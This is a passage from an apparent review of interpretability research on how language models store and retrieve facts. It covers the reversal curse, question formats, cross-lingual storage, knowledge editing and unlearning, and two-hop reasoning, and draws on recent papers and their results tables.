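The same matrix can therefore represent a relation and, when transposed, its inverse. If $M_{\text{husband}}$ identifies a woman's husband, its transpose should identify a man's wife. Matrices estimated from the model's activations did work this way. A model that failed on the missing facts showed no such structure.

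They then edited the models to give women in the first half of the families new husbands, fine-tuning one MLP matrix at a time. Both kinds of model learned the edited facts almost perfectly. In the models with the bilinear structure, the change also spread to related facts, including who the new husband's wife is, but in the others it hardly spread. The training data for these families had contained both directions, so the models could have stored "husband" and "wife" separately and still answered both correctly. An edit to one that also changes the other is therefore much better evidence of shared storage than correct answers to both.

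The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a transformer trained only on next-token prediction can avoid the reversal curse. They haven't shown that large pretrained models contain this structure, and the BAKE results suggest that it is at least not common enough in those models for ordinary edits to benefit from it. Kim and colleagues also doubt that any single structure covers all knowledge.

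### Diffusion models need both edits

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that an edit to a fact in one direction doesn't carry over to the other, even in diffusion language models. These models fill in masked words in any order, with attention in both directions, so a single sentence can train them to predict A from B as well as B from A, which might seem to remove the cause of the reversal curse.

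Tracing recall in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, showed that the first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the vector of whichever entity is visible. This wording can come after the entity, as "is in the country of" does after "Colosseum", whereas in a left-to-right model an entity's vector can't reflect later words. LLaDA's early MLP layers look up the fact from this combination, so the lookup key depends on the entity, the phrasing and the direction of the question.

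The team tested edits by applying ROME's method to LLaDA and Dream-7B, another diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of BAKE's reverse questions on which each model favoured the new answer.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Forward only | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Forward and reverse, fitted to many partly masked versions | 63.2 | 83.6 |

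The scores start above 20% because the unedited models already favoured the new answer in some cases, so these scores can't be compared with those for LLaMA-3. The forward edit made no real difference to scores on the reverse questions, but an explicit reverse edit made a large difference.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much a question's key overlaps with the edited key, using the same fraction that determined how far the Pantheon's output moved in the earlier example. For reverse questions in LLaDA, the overlap was only 0.08 after the forward edit, compared with about 0.6 for rephrased forward questions. Adding the reverse edit raised the overlap for reverse questions to 0.56. So, at least for edits to these layers, the two directions of a fact behave like separate entries.

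### The same fact in six question formats

The form of a question can matter as well as its direction. Kim and colleagues mention a finding from *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) as a sign that the knowledge is there but hard to retrieve: models that can't generate a reversed answer can sometimes pick it out in a multiple-choice question. A simpler explanation may be that A is one of the options, so the model can use the forward fact, "A is B".

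In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied question formats much more fully. In their first experiment, they tracked 230 facts across 105 published checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from the main pretraining stage. The facts covered five relations, such as a country's capital and the instrument a person plays. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten phrasings per format.

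They reasoned that if all formats draw on one store, a fact should become available in all of them together. A model may of course know that Paris is the capital of France before it can handle multiple-choice questions. Write $E(f,t)$ for the first checkpoint at which the model reliably recalls fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ for the first at which it recalls $f$ in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ for the first at which it can handle the format. A single store then predicts

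$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

The team counted a fact as reliably recalled if the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 across phrasings. They counted a model as able to handle a format once it recalled at least 25% of the facts in that format.

| Format | Example | Model can handle it from | Facts recalled on time |
|---|---|---|---|
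| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap for the answer | 70,000 steps | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 steps | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 steps | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two options | 868,000 steps | 41.9% |
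| Verification | "The capital city of France is Paris", true or false | The final stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

Of 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 were testable. The team excluded the others mainly because the fact had first appeared in that format, or because the model had temporarily lost the format or the fact. In 47.9% of the testable combinations, the fact did not appear by the expected checkpoint, though it may have appeared later. The figure stayed close to half at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. In the 32-billion-parameter version it was 50.3%, but fell to 33.5% at the strictest threshold.

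A single store could also produce these failures if it held a fact weakly at first, which might be enough to recognise "Paris" among four options but not to produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts first known in a multiple-choice format appeared on time in formats other than verification in only 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the formats compared. For facts first known in a format that required generating the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. But ranking the formats by difficulty can't explain every failure, because some facts failed to carry over from multiple choice to open questions, for example, while others failed to carry over in the opposite direction.

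Elhelo and colleagues also tested statistically whether a fact is equally well stored for every format. If it is, they argue, the log-probability of the right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. But the particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the final model. This is evidence against a simple additive model, but a single store doesn't have to be additive in log-probability. A probability can't rise above 1, so the log-probabilities for well-known facts will bunch together in an easy format and remain spread out in a hard one.

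### A separate mask for each fact and format

The second experiment looked for the parts of the network involved in recalling each fact. It used different models, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and only facts that each model already knew well in every format. The team dropped the completion format, which doesn't suit chat models, and added two-step questions where the data allowed. For each combination of fact and format, they adapted the method of Bayazit and colleagues to train a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons. Removing the selected components had to stop the model from recalling the fact in that format without affecting the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

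In a representative case, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The team tested with phrasings it had not used to train the masks, and also measured side effects on held-out facts.

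They also tested whether the selected components were sufficient. They replaced the subject in the prompt with meaningless letters, so that "France" became a string of x's, and restored only these components' outputs from the run with the original prompt. This recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy in the target format and much less in other formats. The pattern was similar in the other models, with some exceptions. In the largest one, for example, components selected for filling in the blank also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about languages.

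### Chain-of-thought as another way to the fact

A model that can no longer answer a question directly in one format may still answer it by first reasoning in writing (chain-of-thought). Elhelo and colleagues removed the same components and compared direct answers with answers given after up to 200 tokens of reasoning. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which countries landmarks are in, removing the components for a format lowered direct accuracy in that format by 20% to 72%, but lowered accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%.

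Removing components for other formats had the opposite effect. For each fact, the team chose whichever other format's mask did the most harm. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. The team concludes that reasoning draws on components that the model uses for other formats. This seems plausible, because a model that writes "The Colosseum is in Italy" before choosing an option has completed a sentence and can then take the answer from its own text. However, some of the extra harm could come from the longer outputs, which give damaged components more chances to cause an error.

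### Separate storage or separate access

The masks for different formats of the same fact shared no components, but only because the team had trained them one after another and excluded any component an earlier mask had selected. When they repeated the search without this rule, the masks worked about as well and remained almost separate. On average, two masks for the same fact shared about 5% of their combined neurons and 0.6% of their combined heads, compared with 0.4% for random neurons from the same layers. The rule therefore didn't cause the separation, although the masks share more neurons than expected by chance.

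It's harder to say whether 5% is low, because two searches for the same fact in the same format might also select different components. Elhelo and colleagues leave counting the sufficient subsets within one format to future work.

The separation also varies with the question format. The team gave each mask a score that starts at 0 for perfect separation and rises if the mask fails to remove its target completely or causes damage elsewhere. The average was 0.11 for formats that require generating an answer and 0.21 for those that require choosing or judging one. Some of this difference may not reflect shared components, since a mask that fails to remove its target gets a higher score even if it damages nothing else.

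The more basic problem is that the masks may show separate access rather than separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues argue against this. If a fact were stored once and read out separately for each format, they reason, removing a readout should damage every fact in that format, and removing the store should damage the fact in every format, but their masks did neither.

But the training objective penalised both kinds of damage, so the search would have avoided any shared store. A readout can also be specific to one fact. Early layers might add "Paris" to the vector for "France" in every format, while a few later neurons pass it on only when the prompt is a multiple-choice question about France. Removing those neurons would give the observed result. The sufficiency test can't exclude this, because the restored outputs already contain whatever the earlier layers supplied.

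Elhelo and colleagues reply that a readout this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. That is reasonable if they claim only that different components support different formats. But the distinction matters a great deal to someone trying to delete the fact, because one well-placed change to a shared store could remove it in every format, whereas separate stores would each need their own change. To test whether the store is shared, one could train a mask to remove a fact in some formats and then try it on formats left out of the training. If the fact disappeared there too, while other facts remained intact, the formats would probably depend on something in common.

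## One fact in several languages

A model that places the Colosseum in Italy when prompted in English may not do so when prompted in Hindi. Under the interlingua hypothesis, a model has a single store of facts for all languages. The early layers turn the English or Hindi name into a common representation of the Colosseum, one set of weights supplies its country, and the late layers express the answer in the language of the prompt. The alternative is that a model has a separate store for each language, learned from text in that language.

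If a model uses the same store of facts for all its languages, a fact that appears only in its English training text should be available in Hindi once the model knows Hindi well enough, and editing the fact in English should also change the Hindi answer. If each language has its own store, recall in Hindi should depend on how often the fact appears in Hindi text, and an English edit should not change the Hindi answer. A model could also share some facts across languages and store others separately.

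### Exposure in one language, recall in another

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For each fact and language, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the object. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of correct recall correlated closely with the logarithm of this count (r = 0.93). Separate stores for each language would produce this pattern, but a shared store might produce some of it too, because facts that are common in Arabic or Russian text tend to be common in English text.

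The model also recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question, including 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer from English. The model's internal vectors for a prompt and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the recalled facts concerned relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess is often right.

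Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what a model could read in its second language. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. The model then chose the right object from five similar candidates in Persian for 32.4% of the facts, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on the full Persian text and 26.0% for the original model, which had no Persian training. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no significant difference.

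Some English knowledge evidently reached Persian. In Persian, the model chose correctly for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of the others, a much larger gap than in the original model (27.5% and 24.1%). Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text showed almost no transfer, while accuracy reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. This is a hard test of sharing, however, because a model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may not recognise it, and would then fail even if both languages used the same store of facts. Oji and colleagues also added neutral Persian sentences containing the names, but this lowered accuracy to 28.0%, possibly because the model learned the names without linking them to the English ones.

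### Two copies of English

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on text that included 2,048 invented facts, so they could control how often a model read each fact in each language. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, they model the accuracy on questions in A as

$$\text{acc}_A = c + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

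The score is $100 \times \beta_B / \beta_A$, averaged over both directions. A score of 1% means that a hundred exposures in the other language have about the same effect as one in the language of the question.

| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not reported |
| Two copies of English | −2.6% | −1.5% |

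English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and vocabulary, any of which could hinder sharing. In the last row, the only difference is that each word or piece of a word has one token in the first copy and another in the second. This prevented any transfer, even when both copies consisted of the same texts. (The slightly negative scores are noise.) The model learned embeddings with a similar overall structure for both copies, but did not match each token to its counterpart.

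When Gaber and colleagues forced each pair of matching tokens to share 20% of their embedding, the score rose to 8.6%. Sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. They also rewrote Arabic in English tokens, replacing each word with a dictionary translation but keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, whereas a shuffled dictionary raised it only to 3.0%. Shared tokens therefore help if they have the same meaning in both languages, though in this case most of the separation remained.

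These results are strong evidence for separate stores, at least in models of this kind. If training on a fact in English barely improves recall in Arabic, the model has to learn the fact again in Arabic, and presumably adds something new to its weights. But each model was trained on only two languages, and on less text than is now usual for models of its size. The English–Arabic training text also excluded translations of the same document, and such parallel text encourages sharing between languages.

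### When training produces a shared representation

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) produced both outcomes in small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters. They invented two languages, each a set of sentence templates with its own words, and used them to state where and when people were born and died. The names, cities and years were the same in both languages. Some facts appeared in both languages during training, and the rest in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

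To measure how far a model had unified the two languages, the team calculated

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the model's representations of the same fact in each language, over several phrasings, and sim is their average cosine similarity. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. The correlation was 0.94 when they compared gradients, which describe how each sentence would change the weights during training. Similar gradients suggest that two sentences use similar weights, so the second version comes closer to measuring shared storage.

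The models tended to keep the languages apart when the language helped to predict the answer and when the language was easy to recognise. Transfer was worst when particular cities and years appeared much more often in one language than in the other. In another experiment, the models read individual characters instead of whole words. They transferred more facts when both languages used lower-case letters than when one used capitals, which made the languages easy to tell apart.

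The names probably explain much of the contrast with the two copies of English. "Alice Brown" is the same input in both languages that Blum and colleagues invented, so a question in either language starts from similar material, whereas the copies of English have no tokens in common. Knowing which copy a text belongs to also halves the number of possible next tokens, so a model can predict much better by tracking the copy, even if the copy reveals nothing about the content.

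A shared representation doesn't show how a model acquired a fact. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), which examines the multilingual model mBERT, considers whether the model learned the fact separately in each language and then aligned the results, or transferred it from one language to another. If the model aligned separately learned versions, each may still be stored in its own weights.

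### English edits in other languages

Editing is a more direct test of shared storage, as it was for the two directions of a fact. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested the model in other languages. The table gives the percentage of English CounterFact edits after which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

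| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over well to German but much less well to the more distant languages. The ROME results are harder to interpret because its English edits worked better in German than in English. A model may also favour some of the new answers before any edit, so these percentages may not be entirely due to transfer.

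To explain the pattern, Verma and colleagues compare what an English edit does to a Hindi prompt with what an edit made directly in Hindi would do. Let $r_1$ be the change that the English edit makes to the layer's output for the English key, and $r_2$ the change that a Hindi edit would make for the Hindi key. As in the Pantheon example, the English edit changes the output for the Hindi key by only $\alpha r_1$, where $\alpha$ is the overlap between the two keys. The edit therefore misses its target by

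$$g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$$

They split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp$. The squared gap, relative to the size of the English change, is then

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

The first term is a difference in strength, which greater overlap between the keys could correct. The second is a difference in direction, which no multiple of the English change can supply. These are the averages for ROME at layer 20:

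| From English to | Key overlap $\alpha$ | Ideal overlap $\gamma$ | Part at right angles, relative to $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 |

For Hindi, the first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.81, so the difference in direction accounts for roughly 95% of the squared gap. The choice of layer doesn't explain this, because the part at right angles still averaged 0.77 to 0.80 at the most favourable of seven layers for each of 82 facts.

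They then fine-tuned the model to give the same subject similar representations in different languages. The key overlap rose from 0.025 to 0.618 for Hindi and from 0.212 to 0.858 for German, but the difference in direction remained. The success rate of ROME's edits rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and from 33.6% to 39.5% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points.

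These results fit the decomposition less well than they seem to. In all four languages the overlap went from below its ideal value to well above it, so the first term grew. If we put the averages into the formula, the total gap increased in Urdu, where edits became more successful, and shrank slightly in German, where they became less successful. Averages can hide what happens to individual facts, but in the team's own measurements on single edits, the gap also correlates only weakly with how far an English edit falls short of a native one (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22).

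One likely reason is that many different changes to a layer's output could make the model answer "Spain", and an optimizer finds one of them. The Hindi edit also has to favour the Hindi word for Spain, so some difference in direction would be normal even if both languages shared a single store. To judge how large 0.9 is, we would need to know how far apart two English edits of the same fact are when they start from different phrasings.

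### Edits at right angles

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, compared Chinese and English edits using 1,010 facts chosen mainly for their place in Chinese culture. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B in Chinese, in English or in both. They scored the edits by the share of the new answer that the model reproduced.

| Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
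|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% for Chinese questions after English edits is probably close to what the unedited model would score, rather than a sign of partial transfer. Another editing method, PMET, scored about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the edits were in. If the unedited model would score about the same, almost nothing carried over in either direction.

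At one layer, the weight changes from editing in Chinese and in English were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042. Editing both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of the separate changes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model stores multilingual knowledge in "disjoint subspaces".

The editing formula weakens this conclusion. An edit to a single fact is an outer product of a value change $r$ and an adjusted key $q = C^{-1}k$. The similarity of two such edits is the product of two cosines:

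$$\cos(r_1 q_1^\top,\; r_2 q_2^\top) = \cos(r_1, r_2)\,\cos(q_1, q_2)$$

If each cosine is 0.2, their product is only 0.04. Even identical value changes would give nearly perpendicular edits if the keys hardly overlapped. The additivity also follows largely from the method, because MEMIT's update is close to $RK^\top C^{-1}$, a plain sum over facts, when old facts are weighted much more heavily than new ones. The angles therefore confirm that Chinese and English prompts produce different keys at this layer, but they provide little evidence about what happens elsewhere in the model.

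### Editing and unlearning in several languages

Editing a fact in both languages worked about as well as editing it in each one alone, so one solution is to repeat every edit in every language. But these edits can interfere with one another as they accumulate. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, edit the languages in turn and restrict each update to directions that the keys of earlier edits don't use. They report gains over existing methods of up to 2.20 percentage points in editing accuracy and 5.65 points in tests of general multilingual ability. Their method protects earlier edits but doesn't transfer a fact from one language to another. If the English and German keys for the Colosseum overlapped, the restriction would remove the part of the German update that used the overlap.

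In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to apply an edit written in one language to questions in another. With English edits and Chinese questions, the model scored 94.8 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for MEMIT and 49.9 for ROME. But the model receives the new fact as text from an external memory, so its weights presumably still contain the old one.

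If unlearning fails to transfer between languages, someone could recover a fact deleted in English by asking in Hindi. Verma and colleagues raise this concern for safety-related edits, though they didn't test any. Their key overlaps suggest that a deletion that works like ROME would change the layer's output for the Hindi subject roughly 2.5% as much as for the English one. This estimate may not hold for unlearning methods that retrain many layers. Deletion is also less demanding than editing, because it only has to disrupt the old answer in the other language, not produce a new one.

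### Separate stores or different keys

A shared store can also explain why an edit fails to carry over. If the Hindi and English representations of the Colosseum merge only after the edited layer, the English edit won't change the answer to the Hindi prompt, even though both languages use the same weights after the merge. Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations. They also cite work by Fierro and colleagues suggesting that representations of subjects and relations largely transfer between languages.

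Even if a model stores a fact separately for each language, the entries can share the same weights. One matrix can return "Italy" for an English key and also for a Hindi key that doesn't overlap with it. Each entry would still need its own edit.

A fairer test would use an invented fact, because we would know how the model learned it. Suppose we teach a model the fact only in English and it can then also answer in Hindi. The Hindi answer must depend on weights that the English training changed. If editing the fact in English doesn't change the Hindi answer, we can't treat failed transfer as evidence of separate stores. If the edit does change the Hindi answer, but similar edits fail to transfer for facts that the model learned independently in both languages, separate storage becomes a much better explanation for those failures.

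Activation patching could show why an edit made in English doesn't work in Hindi. After an English edit that moves the Colosseum to Spain, the experimenter would run the Hindi prompt but replace the key at the edited layer with the English one. The same patch in an unedited model should still lead to "Italy", which would confirm that the patch itself doesn't disrupt the answer. If the edited model now gives the Hindi word for Spain, only the key had kept the edit from working, and the rest of the Hindi computation can use the English entry. If it doesn't, Hindi also needs a different value at that layer, or another part of the model is still supplying "Italy".

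## Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also derive a composite fact from other facts in its weights. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two facts, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it links them.

A model can combine the two facts when someone asks. It can also recall the composite directly, if the training text linked Dallas to Austin often enough. And if someone asks which state Dallas is in, the model can work backwards from a consequence. If it links Dallas to Austin and knows that Austin is the capital of Texas, it can infer "Texas" without any stored link between Dallas and Texas. Suppose an edit moves Dallas to California and changes nothing else:

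| How the model answers | Question | Steps | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the parts | Capital of the state containing Dallas? | Dallas → California → Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Recalling a stored composite | Capital of the state containing Dallas? | Dallas → Austin | Austin |
| Inferring a part from its consequences | Which state contains Dallas? | Dallas → Austin → Texas | Texas |

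### A route through Texas and a shortcut

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. One route led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. In the same run, the model apparently combined two facts and also recalled a direct link between the two cities, and both routes added to the score for "Austin". Several mechanisms can add up in a similar way when a model recalls a single fact.

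The intermediate step "Texas" also appears in smaller models. *MicroLens* (2026), which reads a model's internal vectors as words, finds "Texas" at the token "Dallas" by layer 7 of Google's Gemma-3-4B. At the last token, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26, as we would expect if the model works in two steps. Replacing Texas with California at the "Dallas" token again produced "Sacramento". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. An automated method found a group of features for the bridge in 97 of them. Suppressing these features made the right answer less probable, and doubling their strength made it more probable.

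The shortcut is harder to measure. *ADAG* (2026) steered one group of features at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model give the bridge, "Texas", as its answer with a probability of 93%. The probability of "Austin" stayed at about 97% when the steered group had little effect, and fell to 53% when the group was one labelled "Dallas Texas". Even then, "Austin" was still the top answer. A stored composite would explain this, but the model may also have had information about Texas outside this group.

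### When models combine facts, and when they fail

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether a model completes prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in two steps, first recalling Stevie Wonder internally from the indirect description and then using what it knows about his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first step but weaker evidence for the second.

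Biran and colleagues (2024) studied questions that models got wrong even though they knew both facts. They located the first hop in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, and the second in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Their explanation, reflected in the title *Hopping Too Late*, is that the model may find the bridge when too few suitable layers remain for the second hop. To support this, they copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to process them. For many of the failed questions, at least one such copy produced the right answer. As with the search for alternative paths, trying many interventions makes a success more likely, but the result suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge.

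The failures were more severe when both facts were new. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the models completely failed to combine two of them without written reasoning. The models had some success only when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, which shows that they can combine facts internally.

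Having the facts in the prompt is not always enough either. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave newly trained models seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of these other people. No model was reliably right more than a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

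Larger recent models do better. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports that they can answer questions with two or even three hops without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy rises smoothly when the prompt repeats the question or adds meaningless filler tokens. Extra tokens don't add layers, so a lack of depth can't be the only limit on these models' accuracy. Some of the models may occasionally have reasoned in hidden text, which would inflate the results, but Redwood Research considers a significant overestimate unlikely.

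A model may also be able to repeat a fact without being able to use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. The model was more likely to make these inferences when a linear function could easily read the relation from it before fine-tuning. How well the model recalled the facts was a weaker predictor. The inferences were statistical generalisations, not strict two-hop deductions, so the result may not carry over to the Dallas question.

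### Why the second hop may need another copy

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token. If a prompt mentions Texas, the early and middle layers can look up facts about Texas, including its capital. The Dallas question doesn't mention Texas, so the model has to infer it first. By then, some of the layers that would have looked up the capital may already have run. The model can complete the second hop in the later layers only if those layers can also look up the capital.

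Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested this in a 32-layer OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. They taught it new facts that it could combine with facts it already knew. In one set, the new fact was the first hop, so a model that learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo should be able to say that people in his city speak Japanese. In the other set, the new fact was the second hop, so a model that learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

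The team then repeated the training with some layers frozen, so that the new facts could only go into the others. They ranked the right answer among all the answers in the set, with 0 as the best rank. The table gives the average rank for the two-hop questions.

| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
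| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. An experimenter who asked only about John Doe's city would therefore notice no difference between a fact stored in the first 24 layers and one stored in the last 8. But the early version worked much better as a first hop and the late version as a second hop. With no layers frozen, the model could use new facts in both roles, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to store a fact in both places. (Feng and colleagues used the learning rates at which models most reliably combined the facts, and at other rates they often didn't.)

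*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a similar division for single facts learned by fine-tuning. The new weights can supply a fact while the model processes the entity's name or when it reaches the last token. Sometimes the model needs the new weights at both points, and sometimes either point is enough.

A small model trained from scratch shows why the late copy may be missing. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts made of symbols. The model learned every fact individually, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second-hop fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If that fact had appeared only individually, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

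In our example, when the model learns "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a standalone fact, layers 1 to 5 already find "Austin". The upper layers only have to turn this result into an output, and Zhang and colleagues found that a linear function could reproduce almost everything these layers did. In the Dallas question, layers 1 to 5 find "Texas" instead. The upper layers would then have to look up its capital, which they never had to do in training.

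The team tested this explanation by changing the upper layers in two ways. Training these layers to look up the missing facts from internal vectors greatly improved the model's answers to the questions it had failed. In the other test, the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so the model effectively ran through the same four layers twice. It could then answer all types of two-hop question, including those whose second fact it had learned only in isolation. This is good evidence that, at least in this small model, the second copy is necessary only because the later layers have different weights.

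Two earlier studies found the same limit. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), models failed when a fact had never served as a second hop in training, even if it had served as a first hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that models couldn't use a fact in either position if it had appeared only in single-hop questions. The second result partly conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose model eventually learned to use such facts as a first hop. But when the models in the 2025 study wrote out their reasoning, they could always use a fact as a second hop, even if it had never served as one in training. Once a model has written "Texas", it can process the word as an ordinary input token, starting from the first layer.

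For facts learned in pretraining, the evidence comes from the masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained for different question formats. The question "What is the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis?" uses the oasis's location as its first hop and the country's capital as its second. The team could stop the model from using a fact as the second hop with little effect on direct questions about the fact or on its use as a first hop. Second-hop questions had the best separation score of any format, 0.08 on the scale where 0 is perfect. This result shows that the model uses different components in each role, but not that each set of components holds a complete copy of the fact.

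### Which other answers should change

If Dallas moved to California, the capital of its state would change too. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects, and found that editing a fact in a model often failed to change its answers about related facts. Zhong and colleagues (2023) published MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions whose answers should change after an edit. Models that repeated an edited fact correctly did very badly on these questions.

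The need for a late copy explains part of this failure. Suppose ROME changes the capital of Texas to Houston by editing what one middle layer returns when the prompt contains "Texas". In the Dallas question, that layer may receive a quite different key, or the model may look up the capital in a later layer that still returns "Austin". An edit that moves Dallas to California is more likely to work, because it changes the first hop and later layers can then get from California to Sacramento. But it leaves any direct link from Dallas to Austin in place. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend editing a fact throughout the network, though they tested this with fine-tuning, not ROME.

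An edit can also change answers that should stay the same. Changing Dallas's location to California might change Fort Worth's too, as the Colosseum edit moved the Pantheon. The same edit could therefore fail to update the state capital to Sacramento and still wrongly change Fort Worth's location.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, studied both problems in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged knowledge from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, with broad concepts at the top and specific facts at the bottom. They used AlphaEdit to edit knowledge at each level and ReLearn to unlearn it, then asked the models about related knowledge. Editing tended to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. The table gives the percentages of failures on open-ended questions.

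| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Changed related knowledge that should have stayed the same | 35 | 15 |
| Left old knowledge in place | 20 | 35 |
| Created contradictions with related knowledge | 30 | 12 |

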